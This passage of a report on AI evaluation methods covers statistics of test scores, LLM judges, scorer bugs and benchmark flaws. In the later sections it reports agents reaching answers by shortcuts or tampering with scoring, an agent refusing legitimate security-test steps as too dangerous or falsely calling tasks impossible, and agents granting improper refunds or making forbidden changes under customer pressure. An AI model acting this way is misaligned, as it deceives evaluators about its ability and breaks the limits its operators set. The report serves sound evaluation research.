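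Clustering matters less in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories, because tasks from the same repository have much less in common than variants of one maths problem. Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two repositories give about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random from all 500.

Repeated answers to the same question also form a cluster. If the insurer runs each of its 200 questions five times, it has 1,000 marks but still only 200 questions. Miller splits the variance into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from differences among answers to the same question. Repeats reduce only the second. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds.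 With 200 such questions, the margin is 6.9 points with one answer each and 4.7 with five, but an analyst who treated the 1,000 marks as independent would report 3.1.

Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to reduce the noise, unless the product will run at that setting, because it changes the behaviour under test. It can also reduce the variation between answers to the same question while making the score depend more on which questions are in the test. For example, a true/false question that the model used to get right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and one it used to get right 40% of the time becomes one it always gets wrong.

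### Comparing two versions

Suppose the insurer tests two versions of its assistant, A and B, on the same 400 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 280 | 40 |
| A wrong | 20 | 60 |

A scores 80% and B scores 75%. If the insurer treats these as results from two separate tests, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 2.9 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 10.8 points, which includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance.

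A paired analysis compares the versions question by question. The difference is +1 on the 40 questions that only A got right, −1 on the 20 that only B got right, and 0 on the other 340. The standard error of the average difference is

√((60/400 − 0.05²) / 400),

or 1.9 points. The interval now runs from 1.2 to 8.8 points, which is good evidence that A is better. Pairing helps because the two versions tend to find the same questions hard. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores and has less effect on the gap between them.

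Comparing two systems this way requires both systems' scores on each item. Published averages aren't enough, which is a practical reason for developers to release item-level results.

The same arithmetic shows how many questions a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, Miller's formula comes to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²,

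where V is the variance of the question-by-question differences. In the insurer's test V is 0.1475, so detecting a 5-point difference takes about 460 questions and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 2,900. Miller works through an example with a 3-point difference, gets 969, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. Few companies will write that many about one insurance policy.

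Asking each question several times can help a lot here. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, random variation in the answers usually matters more than the choice of questions. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, for example, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant with one answer per problem and no pairing. Pairing lowered this to 8 points, and pairing with averages over many answers to between 2 and 4. Two versions of one product may behave differently from Wang's pairs of models, so the insurer would do best to estimate V from a small trial of its own.

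### A test with no failures

Some failures, such as the assistant revealing one customer's details to another, are so serious that the insurer hopes to see none. A test with no failures still doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of n passes in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. So the insurer needs 299 passes in a row before it can put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

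As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is 3/n. The insurer's 200 questions could therefore show only that the rate is below 1.5%, and supporting a limit of 0.1% would take 2,995 tests without a failure. If the assistant fails once, the insurer needs 473 tests in total to support the original 1% limit. Even a 1% limit may be too high for a busy service, since it allows 100 failures a month in 10,000 conversations.

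The calculation assumes that the items are drawn independently and at random from the relevant use. Thirty requests with ten wordings each are not 300 independent tests. Requests that staff invent aren't a random sample of what customers ask, and staff may not think of the dangerous ones. The calculation also assumes that the scorer detects every failure. If it detects only 80% of leaks, 299 clean results are compatible with a true leak rate of up to 1.25%.

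### At least one success, or success every time

Pass@k is the usual name for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced the name pass^k for the chance that all k succeed.

The right measure depends on what a single success or failure leads to. Pass@k suits a coding tool that can run tests on several candidate programs and keep one that works. It also suits security testing, where an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. All-k success suits work where every attempt counts and nobody filters out the bad ones, such as registering claims. If the insurer wants to know only what share of customers get a correct answer, the ordinary pass rate is enough. All-k success adds information about whether customers who make the same request get equally good service.

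Neither measure can be calculated from the average score alone. The earlier figure of 42% for three successes in a row applies to an assistant with a 75% chance of success on every task. An assistant that always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest would also average 75%, but it would score 75% on both measures. The first assistant is erratic, while the second has consistent failures that its developers can look for and fix.

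Current agents can be quite erratic across attempts at the same task. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 26 of 48 tasks, but succeeded all three times on only 15. With so few tasks, each success rate has a margin of error of 13 or 14 percentage points. On one group of tasks in the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored the same on both measures, so on each task it either succeeded every time or failed every time.

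### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

All these calculations treat the marks as correct. If an LLM judge gave the marks, a longer test gives a more precise estimate of the share of answers the judge accepts, which may differ from the share that are right. To correct the score, an evaluator needs the judge's sensitivity (the share of right answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects). The evaluator can estimate both from a calibration set, which contains answers marked by both people and the judge. Judges give different marks to the same answers, so each needs its own calibration.

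The judge's pass rate consists of right answers it correctly accepted and wrong answers it accepted by mistake. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 gives an observed rate of 0.80, the true rate is 0.50/0.65, or about 0.77. Out of 200 answers, about 154 are right and 46 are wrong. The judge accepts about 146 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones, 160 in total.

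Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the error can go in either direction. This judge overstates any true rate below 86% and understates any rate above it. When an assistant makes few mistakes, the judge has few wrong answers to accept, so it rejects more right answers than it accepts wrong ones.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Suppose the calibration set has 100 right and 100 wrong answers. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected 77% has a margin of about 10 points, compared with 5.5 for the raw score. Having the judge mark an unlimited number of answers would reduce the margin only to 6.0. If staff had put the same effort into marking 200 randomly chosen test answers, the margin would have been 5.8 without a judge.

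The insurer would therefore be better off without this judge, unless it can reuse the calibration for many later tests. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and found that direct human marking was more precise than any of them. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge was more precise than direct human marking.

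Reusing a judge's calibration across models carries a risk, because the judge can be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when marking Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 when marking Gemma 3 12B's. In one biology comparison, using a single calibration for both models put the wrong model ahead, with an interval that made the result look secure. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model's answers before sharing a calibration between them.

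Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, is another way to combine many judge marks with a few human ones. For a pass rate, the estimate is

(judge's pass rate on the large set) + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate on the small set).

Suppose staff mark the 200 answers above and find 154 right, while the judge accepted 160. The judge's acceptance rate is then 3 points too high. If it accepts 82% of 2,000 more answers, subtracting those 3 points gives an estimate of 79% right. The margin of error is 4.9 points, compared with 5.8 from the 200 human marks alone. Marking about 85 more answers by hand would reduce the margin by the same amount.

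If the judge is poor, the original method can give a less precise estimate than the human marks alone. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), solves this by giving the judge's marks less weight when they are less useful.

Prediction-powered inference needs the small set to be a random sample of the same kind of answers as the large one. If the insurer filled its calibration set with wrong answers to study the judge's mistakes, the result would be biased. Lee and colleagues show that the sensitivity and specificity formula would still work, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) adds the condition that the predictions must be independent of the human-marked data. The insurer therefore shouldn't use the same 200 staff-marked answers both to tune the judge's prompt and to measure the judge's errors.

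### These items, or items like them

The right margin of error also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the particular items in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the items the test represents.

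If a regulator gave the insurer a fixed list of 200 questions that the assistant had to answer correctly, benchmark accuracy would be the right measure. The only uncertainty would come from the assistant answering the same question differently on different runs. If the 200 questions are examples of what customers might ask, the insurer needs generalized accuracy, which has a wider interval because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. NIST's *New Report* points out that two models can differ significantly on the questions in a benchmark without differing significantly on the population of questions they represent. The simple standard error formula is valid for generalized accuracy but gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy.

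NIST's preferred way to estimate generalized accuracy is a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, each system has an ability and each item has a difficulty, and

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty,

where p is the system's chance of getting the item right. The model treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates its width from the results. Suppose a system has an ability of 2. It has an 88% chance on an item of average difficulty (0), a 73% chance on a harder item (1) and a 95% chance on an easier one (−1). Averaging these chances over the whole curve gives its generalized accuracy.

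Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 models and three benchmarks. The estimates were close to the simple averages, with narrower intervals. The intervals are narrower because the method makes extra assumptions, such as the shape of the curve. They can mislead if those assumptions are wrong, although the method includes some ways to check the assumptions.

A mixed model also shows where the variation comes from. The models that NIST tested averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about reading tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. On the tables, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the arguments, they were less consistent on each question, but their performance differed less between questions. An evaluator who wants a more precise score should therefore add more table questions, but repeating the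 existing questions would help more for the arguments.

Generalized accuracy refers to a population of items similar to those in the test. If claims staff wrote the insurer's questions, the estimate applies to questions that claims staff would write. Customers may ask about a different mix of topics, in which case the insurer needs to reweight the score. They may also ask about things that no test question covers, and reweighting can't correct for that.

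### Pooling results across topics

Many evaluations cover several topics, some with very few items. Suppose the insurer's test has only five questions about legal expenses, and the assistant gets all five right. Reporting 100% for that topic would be rash, but reporting only the overall 80% would ignore the five correct answers. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that uses hierarchical Bayesian models to produce an estimate between the two.

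These models use partial pooling, which moves each topic's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further for topics with less data. The models estimate the strength of this pull from the results. It is strong if the assistant does about equally well on every other topic and weak if its scores vary widely. If the other topics count for as much as 20 extra questions at 80%, the estimate for legal expenses, where the assistant got all 5 questions right, is (5 + 16) / (5 + 20), or 84%.

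A Bayesian analysis gives probabilities for the true pass rate, which can help an insurer apply an acceptance criterion. If the insurer starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely, 174 right answers out of 200 give about a 75% chance that the true rate is above 85%. The insurer still has to decide whether that chance is high enough.

Partial pooling assumes the topics are similar enough for results on one to be evidence about the others. If legal expenses questions depend on a separate document that the assistant often fails to find, successes on water damage are little evidence about them, and pooling could hide the problem. The user also has to choose prior distributions, which describe what is plausible before the test, and check that the fitting procedure has worked. Luettgau and colleagues rate this quality control as difficult.

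A Wilson interval is enough for a single system tested on a few hundred unrelated questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that it did as well as Bayesian methods in that case, and anyone can check the calculation. Hierarchical models become more useful when a test has several levels, such as repeated attempts at each task and several tasks in each topic, and some groups have fewer than about 20 results.

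### Deciding when to stop

Long agent tasks can be expensive, so evaluators may want to stop as soon as they have enough data. But stopping as soon as the result looks good makes false alarms more likely. An evaluator who compares two equally good systems, checks for a significant difference at five evenly spaced points and stops if one appears will report a difference about 14% of the time, even though each check has only a 5% risk of a false alarm.

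The UK AI Security Institute's tool optstop, which works with Inspect, uses precision to determine when to stop collecting data. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes two rules. The tool stops when the interval around the estimated score is narrower than a width the user has set, or when more data no longer narrows it noticeably. It applies these rules to the repeats of each item and to whole groups of items. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so that rare successes have a chance to appear before it stops.

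Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten trials per item. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, and the score never differed from the full run's by more than 2.2 points. The savings were large partly because the plan called for ten trials per item, and a test with one or two has fewer to cut. In the settings with continuous scores, the tool stopped after 54 to 142 trials, so it never reached some of the items. That may be fine for an average score, but the insurer could miss a failure that occurs on only a few items.

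The method assumes that results within a group are interchangeable and that items run in random order. Inspect doesn't shuffle items by default, so if a file lists the easy questions first, the tool could stop before it reaches the hard ones. An interval may also stop shrinking while it is still too wide for the decision at hand. Even a narrow interval can be inaccurate. In one of Pilditch's simulations of the underlying hierarchical model, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

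Evaluators can try the tool without losing any data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping* suggests applying it first to a finished evaluation, then running it alongside a full one to see what it would have saved, and only then allowing it to stop a test. The insurer may as well run all 200 of its short questions, because they cost so little to run.

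## Experiments and audits that test the tests

A margin of error allows for luck in which questions a test contains and in how the model answers them, but not for a wrong reference answer, a faulty scorer or an arbitrary choice of prompt. Researchers look for these problems by changing the test while keeping the AI system the same, or by reviewing the test's items, scores and transcripts.

### One model, several scores

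In 2023, Meta's LLaMA 65B scored much lower on MMLU on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the AI company Hugging Face, than in its published results. To find out why, Hugging Face's staff ran the comparison of three MMLU implementations mentioned earlier: the original code, EleutherAI's harness and HELM. They described it in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* According to Analytics India Magazine, LLaMA 65B scored 48.8% with the harness, against a published 63.7% with the original code. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so each score has a margin of error of less than one point, and chance can't explain a gap of about 15 points. When the staff averaged the three versions, a rival model called Falcon fell below LLaMA.

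Later comparisons found smaller gaps. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) lists two MMLU scores for each model it covers. The two scores differ by 0.2 points for Llama 3 70B and by 3.5 for Mistral's 7B model. Stanford publishes every raw prompt and prediction, so readers can look at individual questions to investigate a gap.

### Rewording the request and running it again

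An agent's score can change even when the code stays the same. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA, such as looking things up on the web, and 26 airline tasks from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. They ran each task five times, then tried five rewordings of the instructions. In further runs, they made tools fail 20% of the time and changed the format of the data that tools returned.

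To measure consistency, they took the success rate p on each task and averaged

(2p − 1)²

over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task gets 1, one that succeeds in four gets 0.36, and one that succeeds in three gets 0.04. An agent that always fails also gets 1, so the measure only makes sense next to the success rate. Consistency was low for all the models, although the researchers had set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it.

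To measure the effect of rewording, they divided the success rate on the reworded tasks by the original rate and capped the result at 1. A drop from 80% to 72% gives 0.9. Models differed a lot on this measure, and the latest ones were only modestly better. Most still performed well when tools failed or formats changed, so it is odd that a paraphrase could make them fail. An insurer's customers will use both "cancel my policy" and "end my cover" to make the same request. The measure may understate the problem, because the ratio stays at 1 if a rewording makes a model fail some tasks and succeed at as many others that it had failed before.

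Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. The overall reliability score is an equal-weighted average of consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Different weights could give a different trend. The newest models in the study date from mid-2026, so later ones may do better.

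The language of a test can also change its results. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) studied an agent on τ-bench's retail tasks. The agent got stuck in 9.8% of conversations when its documents were in English, but in only 0.65% when Chen translated the descriptions of its tools into Chinese. Its success rate rose by 9.6 points. The English runs came from an earlier batch, so something else may have changed in between. When the simulated customer wrote in Chinese rather than English, the agent got stuck about twice as often in retail tasks but less than half as often in airline tasks. Evaluators therefore can't correct for language by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

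### Compute budget and provider

A longer run costs more but gives an agent more chances to recover from mistakes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite a study of cybersecurity agents whose performance rose log-linearly with the number of tokens used, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same amount to the score. If an agent solved 20% of tasks with 100,000 tokens and 30% with a million, this pattern would predict about 40% with ten million. A test with a small budget could therefore seriously understate what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model.

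Time limits have a similar effect, as the Terminal-Bench case showed. Kirgis and colleagues report that small gains in efficiency can make a large difference to accuracy when a timeout cuts agents off. Whether a limit is a flaw depends on what the result is used to show. An insurer that will pay for at most 50,000 tokens per customer should test with that limit, but it shouldn't present the result as the most the model can do.

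The company that hosts a model can affect results too. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the variation at zero temperature partly to server load, which changes how the hardware groups requests and rounds numbers. Chen couldn't rerun an earlier experiment because the provider didn't offer fixed versions of its models. Neither study ran one model on several providers, so they don't show how much results differ between providers.

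### When scorers disagree

A benchmark like τ-bench comes with the right outcome for each task, so its scorer can compare the final database with the correct one. A company with a live service has no such answer key and often uses an LLM judge to read the conversation instead. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested whether the two methods give the same verdicts.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, played customer-service agents on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. With four levels of safeguards and three repetitions, this produced 2,160 conversations. Im scored each one in four ways:

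- the benchmark's native scoring, which uses the full answer key
- an LLM judge (GPT-4.1 mini) that read the transcript
- the same judge with the company's policy document added
- a commit-boundary check, a simple rule that compares whether the agent changed the database with whether the task called for a change

When the judge marked the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of conversations, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 that native scoring failed. In one of these, a customer asked to cancel a booking, and the agent did so even though the airline's policy didn't allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it. Running a judge twice is an easy check, but here it would have given false reassurance.

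To find out which scorer was right, two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any scorer's verdict. One was Im and the other worked at the same organisation. They found 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change. Im also tried stronger judges on these 120 conversations, with full transcripts:

| Scorer | Agreement with people on whether the agent handled the request correctly | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
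|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Commit-boundary check | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

The policy document made almost no difference to the weaker judge, but it made the stronger judge so strict that the judge failed most of the good conversations along with all the forbidden changes.

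The boundary check looks better in this table than it really is. Im counted a change as forbidden only if the answer key required no change, which is exactly what the check tests for, so it could hardly miss one. But it caught only 24 of the 53 conversations in which the labellers found the agent's decision about changing data wrong. In most of the rest, the task required a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. Someone must also specify in advance which requests should lead to a change. This is manageable for an insurer's assistant that registers claims, and the check could run alongside a judge that assesses clarity.

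None of the four original scorers detected policy breaches well, and all did slightly worse than a rule that answers "compliant" every time. The two labellers also found this hard. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Im's safeguards checked each change before the agent made it, but they didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. The transcripts suggest one reason. In one conversation, a safeguard repeatedly rejected a valid request because it couldn't confirm the order's status, which was at character 950 of a tool's output. The safeguard received only the first 800 characters.

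### A scoring fault that changed the ranking

In Chen's harness, an agent that did nothing and said goodbye passed τ-bench's database check, because the scorer was comparing the reference solution with itself. To work out the correct result of a task, the scorer resets the database and carries out the reference solution on it, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. This doesn't affect scores from the benchmark's own software, which uses the first result the scorer returns. Chen's harness, however, scored each conversation separately after it had ended, when the database already held the reference solution.

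Chen corrected the scores by replaying the agents' recorded actions on a clean database. All 33,402 tool outputs matched the originals, which is good evidence that the replay was accurate. The correction lowered the success rate across 4,320 conversations from 94.3% to 65.5%.

The scorer's fault inflated some agents' scores more than others. After the correction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 98.0% to 64.4% and from first place to third. Qwen3.7-Plus fell from 97.7% to 73.1% but moved into first place, although its lead over Qwen3.8-Max was too small to be conclusive. DeepSeek and Qwen3.7-Plus had been 0.3 points apart before the correction, well within the margin of error. Afterwards, Qwen3.7-Plus led DeepSeek by 8.8 points, with an interval from 2.0 to 15.6 that excludes zero.

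Chen then wrote eight checks for scorers. For example, scoring a conversation twice must give the same verdict, an agent that does nothing must fail a task that requires action, and the reference solution must pass. To test the checks, Chen put deliberate defects into the scorers for three sets of tasks. The checks caught 54 of the 57 combinations of defect and task set in which the defect visibly changed the scorer's behaviour. They missed a scorer that hides its own errors, and they can't detect one that accepts "130" when the answer is "30". Chen invented the defects, so this result doesn't measure how many unknown faults the checks would find. The method also didn't work on another agent benchmark, AppWorld, because outside software couldn't reconstruct the correct final state from its logs. Even so, an insurer could easily run the do-nothing agent and the reference solution through its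 own test before trusting any other score.

### Faults in the tasks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a sound agent benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the skill the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that a passing mark shows the agent completed the task. They turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The table shows some of the effects of these flaws.

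| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as a success when the right response is to refuse | An agent that returns empty replies scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance software jobs | The tests aren't isolated from the agent | An agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The test inputs vary too little | About 31 points too high |
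| WebArena, web browsing | The text matching is lenient, and nobody had validated the LLM judge | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Live websites changed after the benchmark came out | 28 points too low for one agent |

The do-nothing agent beat a GPT-4o agent, which had scored 35% on the same airline tasks. The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures are scores a worthless agent could get, and they don't show that real agents on a leaderboard got their scores that way.

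Some developers have since adopted the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports on a benchmark in which agents try to improve published machine-learning results. Its developers went through the checklist and named the lack of a human baseline as their main gap. They had also tried the tasks out first and closed the shortcuts this exposed.

Other flaws in the same τ-bench tasks pushed scores down. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. LLM judges assessed whether the failing grades were deserved, and the researchers then checked each task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks: nine had reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the 13 agents'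 average chance of completing a task five times in a row from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The search method guaranteed part of that rise, because removing tasks that nearly all agents fail always raises the average. A search that starts from failures is also unlikely to find tasks that agents pass when they should fail. But the number of flawed tasks is credible, because an earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 for that reason.

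### What transcripts reveal

A total score doesn't show whether an agent failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it refused or gave up. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide written partly by staff of the UK and US government institutes for AI testing, gives an example from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. After a model scored unexpectedly low, the researchers read some of the failed attempts and found that the agent had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped partway through. Counting these attempts as failures would have made the model look less capable, and so less of a security risk, than it was.

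To find out how common this was, the researchers first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". This missed many refusals because models word them in different ways. They then wrote instructions for an LLM scanner that sorted transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 transcripts, the scanner's labels matched a researcher's 99.0% of the time. That figure needs some caution because only one person did the labelling, and the guide names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next. After seeing these results, the researchers also widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include agents that gave up and claimed the task was impossible.

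Kirgis and colleagues list other cases in which a low score had little to do with ability. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks from the research group METR, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results, a scorer that accepted too narrow a range of answers led to a 17% underestimate for Opus 4.5.

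Transcripts can also reveal differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound τ-bench tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally likely to succeed five times in a row, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. That difference would matter to an insurer choosing a model to deal with customers who dispute rejected claims.

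The transcripts themselves can be wrong. Chen cites an audit of 2,334 public records of τ-bench airline runs. In 65.3% of them, the scorer had added the reference solution's actions to the end of the agent's own. In 58 records, the full correct sequence of actions appeared even though the agent had used no tools. Someone who read only those records could easily conclude that the agent had done the work.

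### Shortcuts

Some agents reach the right result in a way that the test's designers didn't intend. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases from METR, the UK and US institutes and others in which agents looked up answers online, copied solutions from places they shouldn't have had access to, or interfered with the scoring. The cases come from many tests and models, and the researchers don't combine them into an overall rate.

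Fixing a test and running it again comes closest to measuring how much its faults distorted the results. Zhu and colleagues did this with CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable websites. They suspected a fault because agents consistently passed one type of attack, and closing an unintended route to a pass lowered success rates by 10%. Correcting a second fault, in how the benchmark recognised another type of attack, removed an overestimate of 32.5 points.

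Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which agents passed 5.2% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 7.7% of those in the related SWE-bench Lite, without a correct fix. Many of these may have been genuine attempts that the tests were too weak to reject. Small errors still matter when leaderboard scores are close, and Zhu and colleagues report that 24% of the top 50 positions for SWE-bench Verified were incorrect.

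Agents may find shortcuts that no designer has thought of, so banning one doesn't rule out others. Kirgis and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators need to read transcripts even when a benchmark is well made. Some people object that a success should count however the agent achieved it, which is reasonable if the same route will be available in the agent's real work. But an insurance assistant that finds the reference answers on the test server won't have them when a customer writes in.

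### Contamination and withheld items

NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent finds information during the test that it wouldn't have in a realistic setting, such as the real fix in a project's version history. Cutting off internet access and removing such files doesn't help if the model saw the test items in training. The audits above don't measure how much training on public items raises scores, so they give no basis for deciding how far to discount scores on an old public benchmark.

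The surest protection is to withhold the test items, as NIST does in its AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST announced the programme on 27 July 2026. Participation is voluntary, and researchers and other experts can contribute datasets and tasks. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tasks have models analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to add language tasks later, so for now the programme is of little use to an insurer with a text assistant.

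Keeping a test closed reduces outside scrutiny. Outsiders found the faults in τ-bench because they could read its tasks, run its code and study its transcripts. They couldn't have done this with a closed test, and a model's developer couldn't have shown that an answer marked wrong was right. For transcripts, Kirgis and colleagues suggest giving controlled access to independent evaluators but not to the public. An organiser could do the same with test items, or publish old ones after replacing them.

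### The same tests at several institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has organised joint exercises in which several government institutes run the same tests. If two institutes test the same model on the same items and get clearly different scores, the cause probably lies in their software, settings or scoring. Dubois and colleagues cite the exercise on agents, published in July 2025, as a source on faults in test environments, including bugs in the virtual machines where agents work. An institute that tested alone could easily mistake such a bug for a weakness in the model.

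Agreement between institutes is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all be using the same faulty test. For example, an agent that does nothing would score 38% on the original τ-bench airline tasks, whether an institute in London or Singapore ran the test.

Even a sound and repeatable test may not predict how well a system will work in use. Suppose the insurer has a second specialist check its 200 reference answers, compares its judge with human markers, reads the transcripts and gets 87% every time. It can then trust that figure for those questions. But its customers may ask about two policies at once, leave out the date of the damage or argue when the answer is no. More checks on the 200 questions won't measure how often those customers will get a right answer.

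## Official guidance on running an evaluation, step by step

After checking its reference answers and scorer, an organisation still has to decide what to test, in what order, and what to do with the result. Three official documents cover most of this. NIST AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026, covers automated benchmark tests of models and agents. The first best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, finished in July 2026, is for outside evaluators who run existing tests on models. IMDA's Starter Kit covers finished applications such as the insurer's assistant. All three are voluntary. NIST took comments on its draft until 31 March 2026 and doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December.

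These documents record what experienced evaluators agree on. NIST calls its practices preliminary and draws them from its own research and its work with US AI companies. IMDA consulted more than 60 companies and drew on a pilot with over 30. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes a "preliminary consensus" from a meeting with industry in San Diego. None of the documents measures whether organisations that follow the steps release fewer bad products. They also aren't independent, because the Network's document builds on NIST's draft and refers readers to the Starter Kit.

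### The decision, the risks and the constructs

Suppose the insurer combines the three procedures into one and applies it to its assistant, starting with the decision it has to make. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from the French evaluation institute INESIA, which tells evaluators to ask what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. The insurer can release the assistant fully, run a pilot with 500 customers in which staff read every conversation, or develop it further. If its managers would release the assistant whatever the score, the test isn't worth paying for.

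IMDA next lists five risks and suggests ways to test an application's output for each. The last column shows how the insurer might apply these tests.

| Risk | What to test | The insurer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Questions inside and outside the application's subject | Answers agree with the policy, and the assistant doesn't invent terms for car insurance |
| Bias in decision making | Results for different groups, and for the same case with one attribute changed | An urgent question reaches staff whatever the customer's name |
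| Undesirable content | Which kinds appear, how easily, and whether the application is too cautious | The assistant isn't abusive, but still answers questions about burglary |
| Data leakage | Which sensitive data leak and how easily | Nobody can obtain another customer's claim |
| Adversarial prompts | Direct attacks, and instructions hidden in documents | A repair invoice with hidden text can't trigger a claim |

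For component tests, the kit suggests running a component alone or removing it to see what changes. The insurer could check whether the search finds the right clause for each question, then switch off the input filter and count how many more attacks succeed.

For each risk, the insurer then defines what it will measure. The International Network asks for a precise definition, a list of what the definition excludes, and separate measurement of any sub-skills. The insurer counts an answer as correct if it agrees with the policy and mentions any exception that applies to the customer. It excludes tone and speed. It scores finding the right clause and explaining it separately, because they are different skills.

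### Finding or writing the test items

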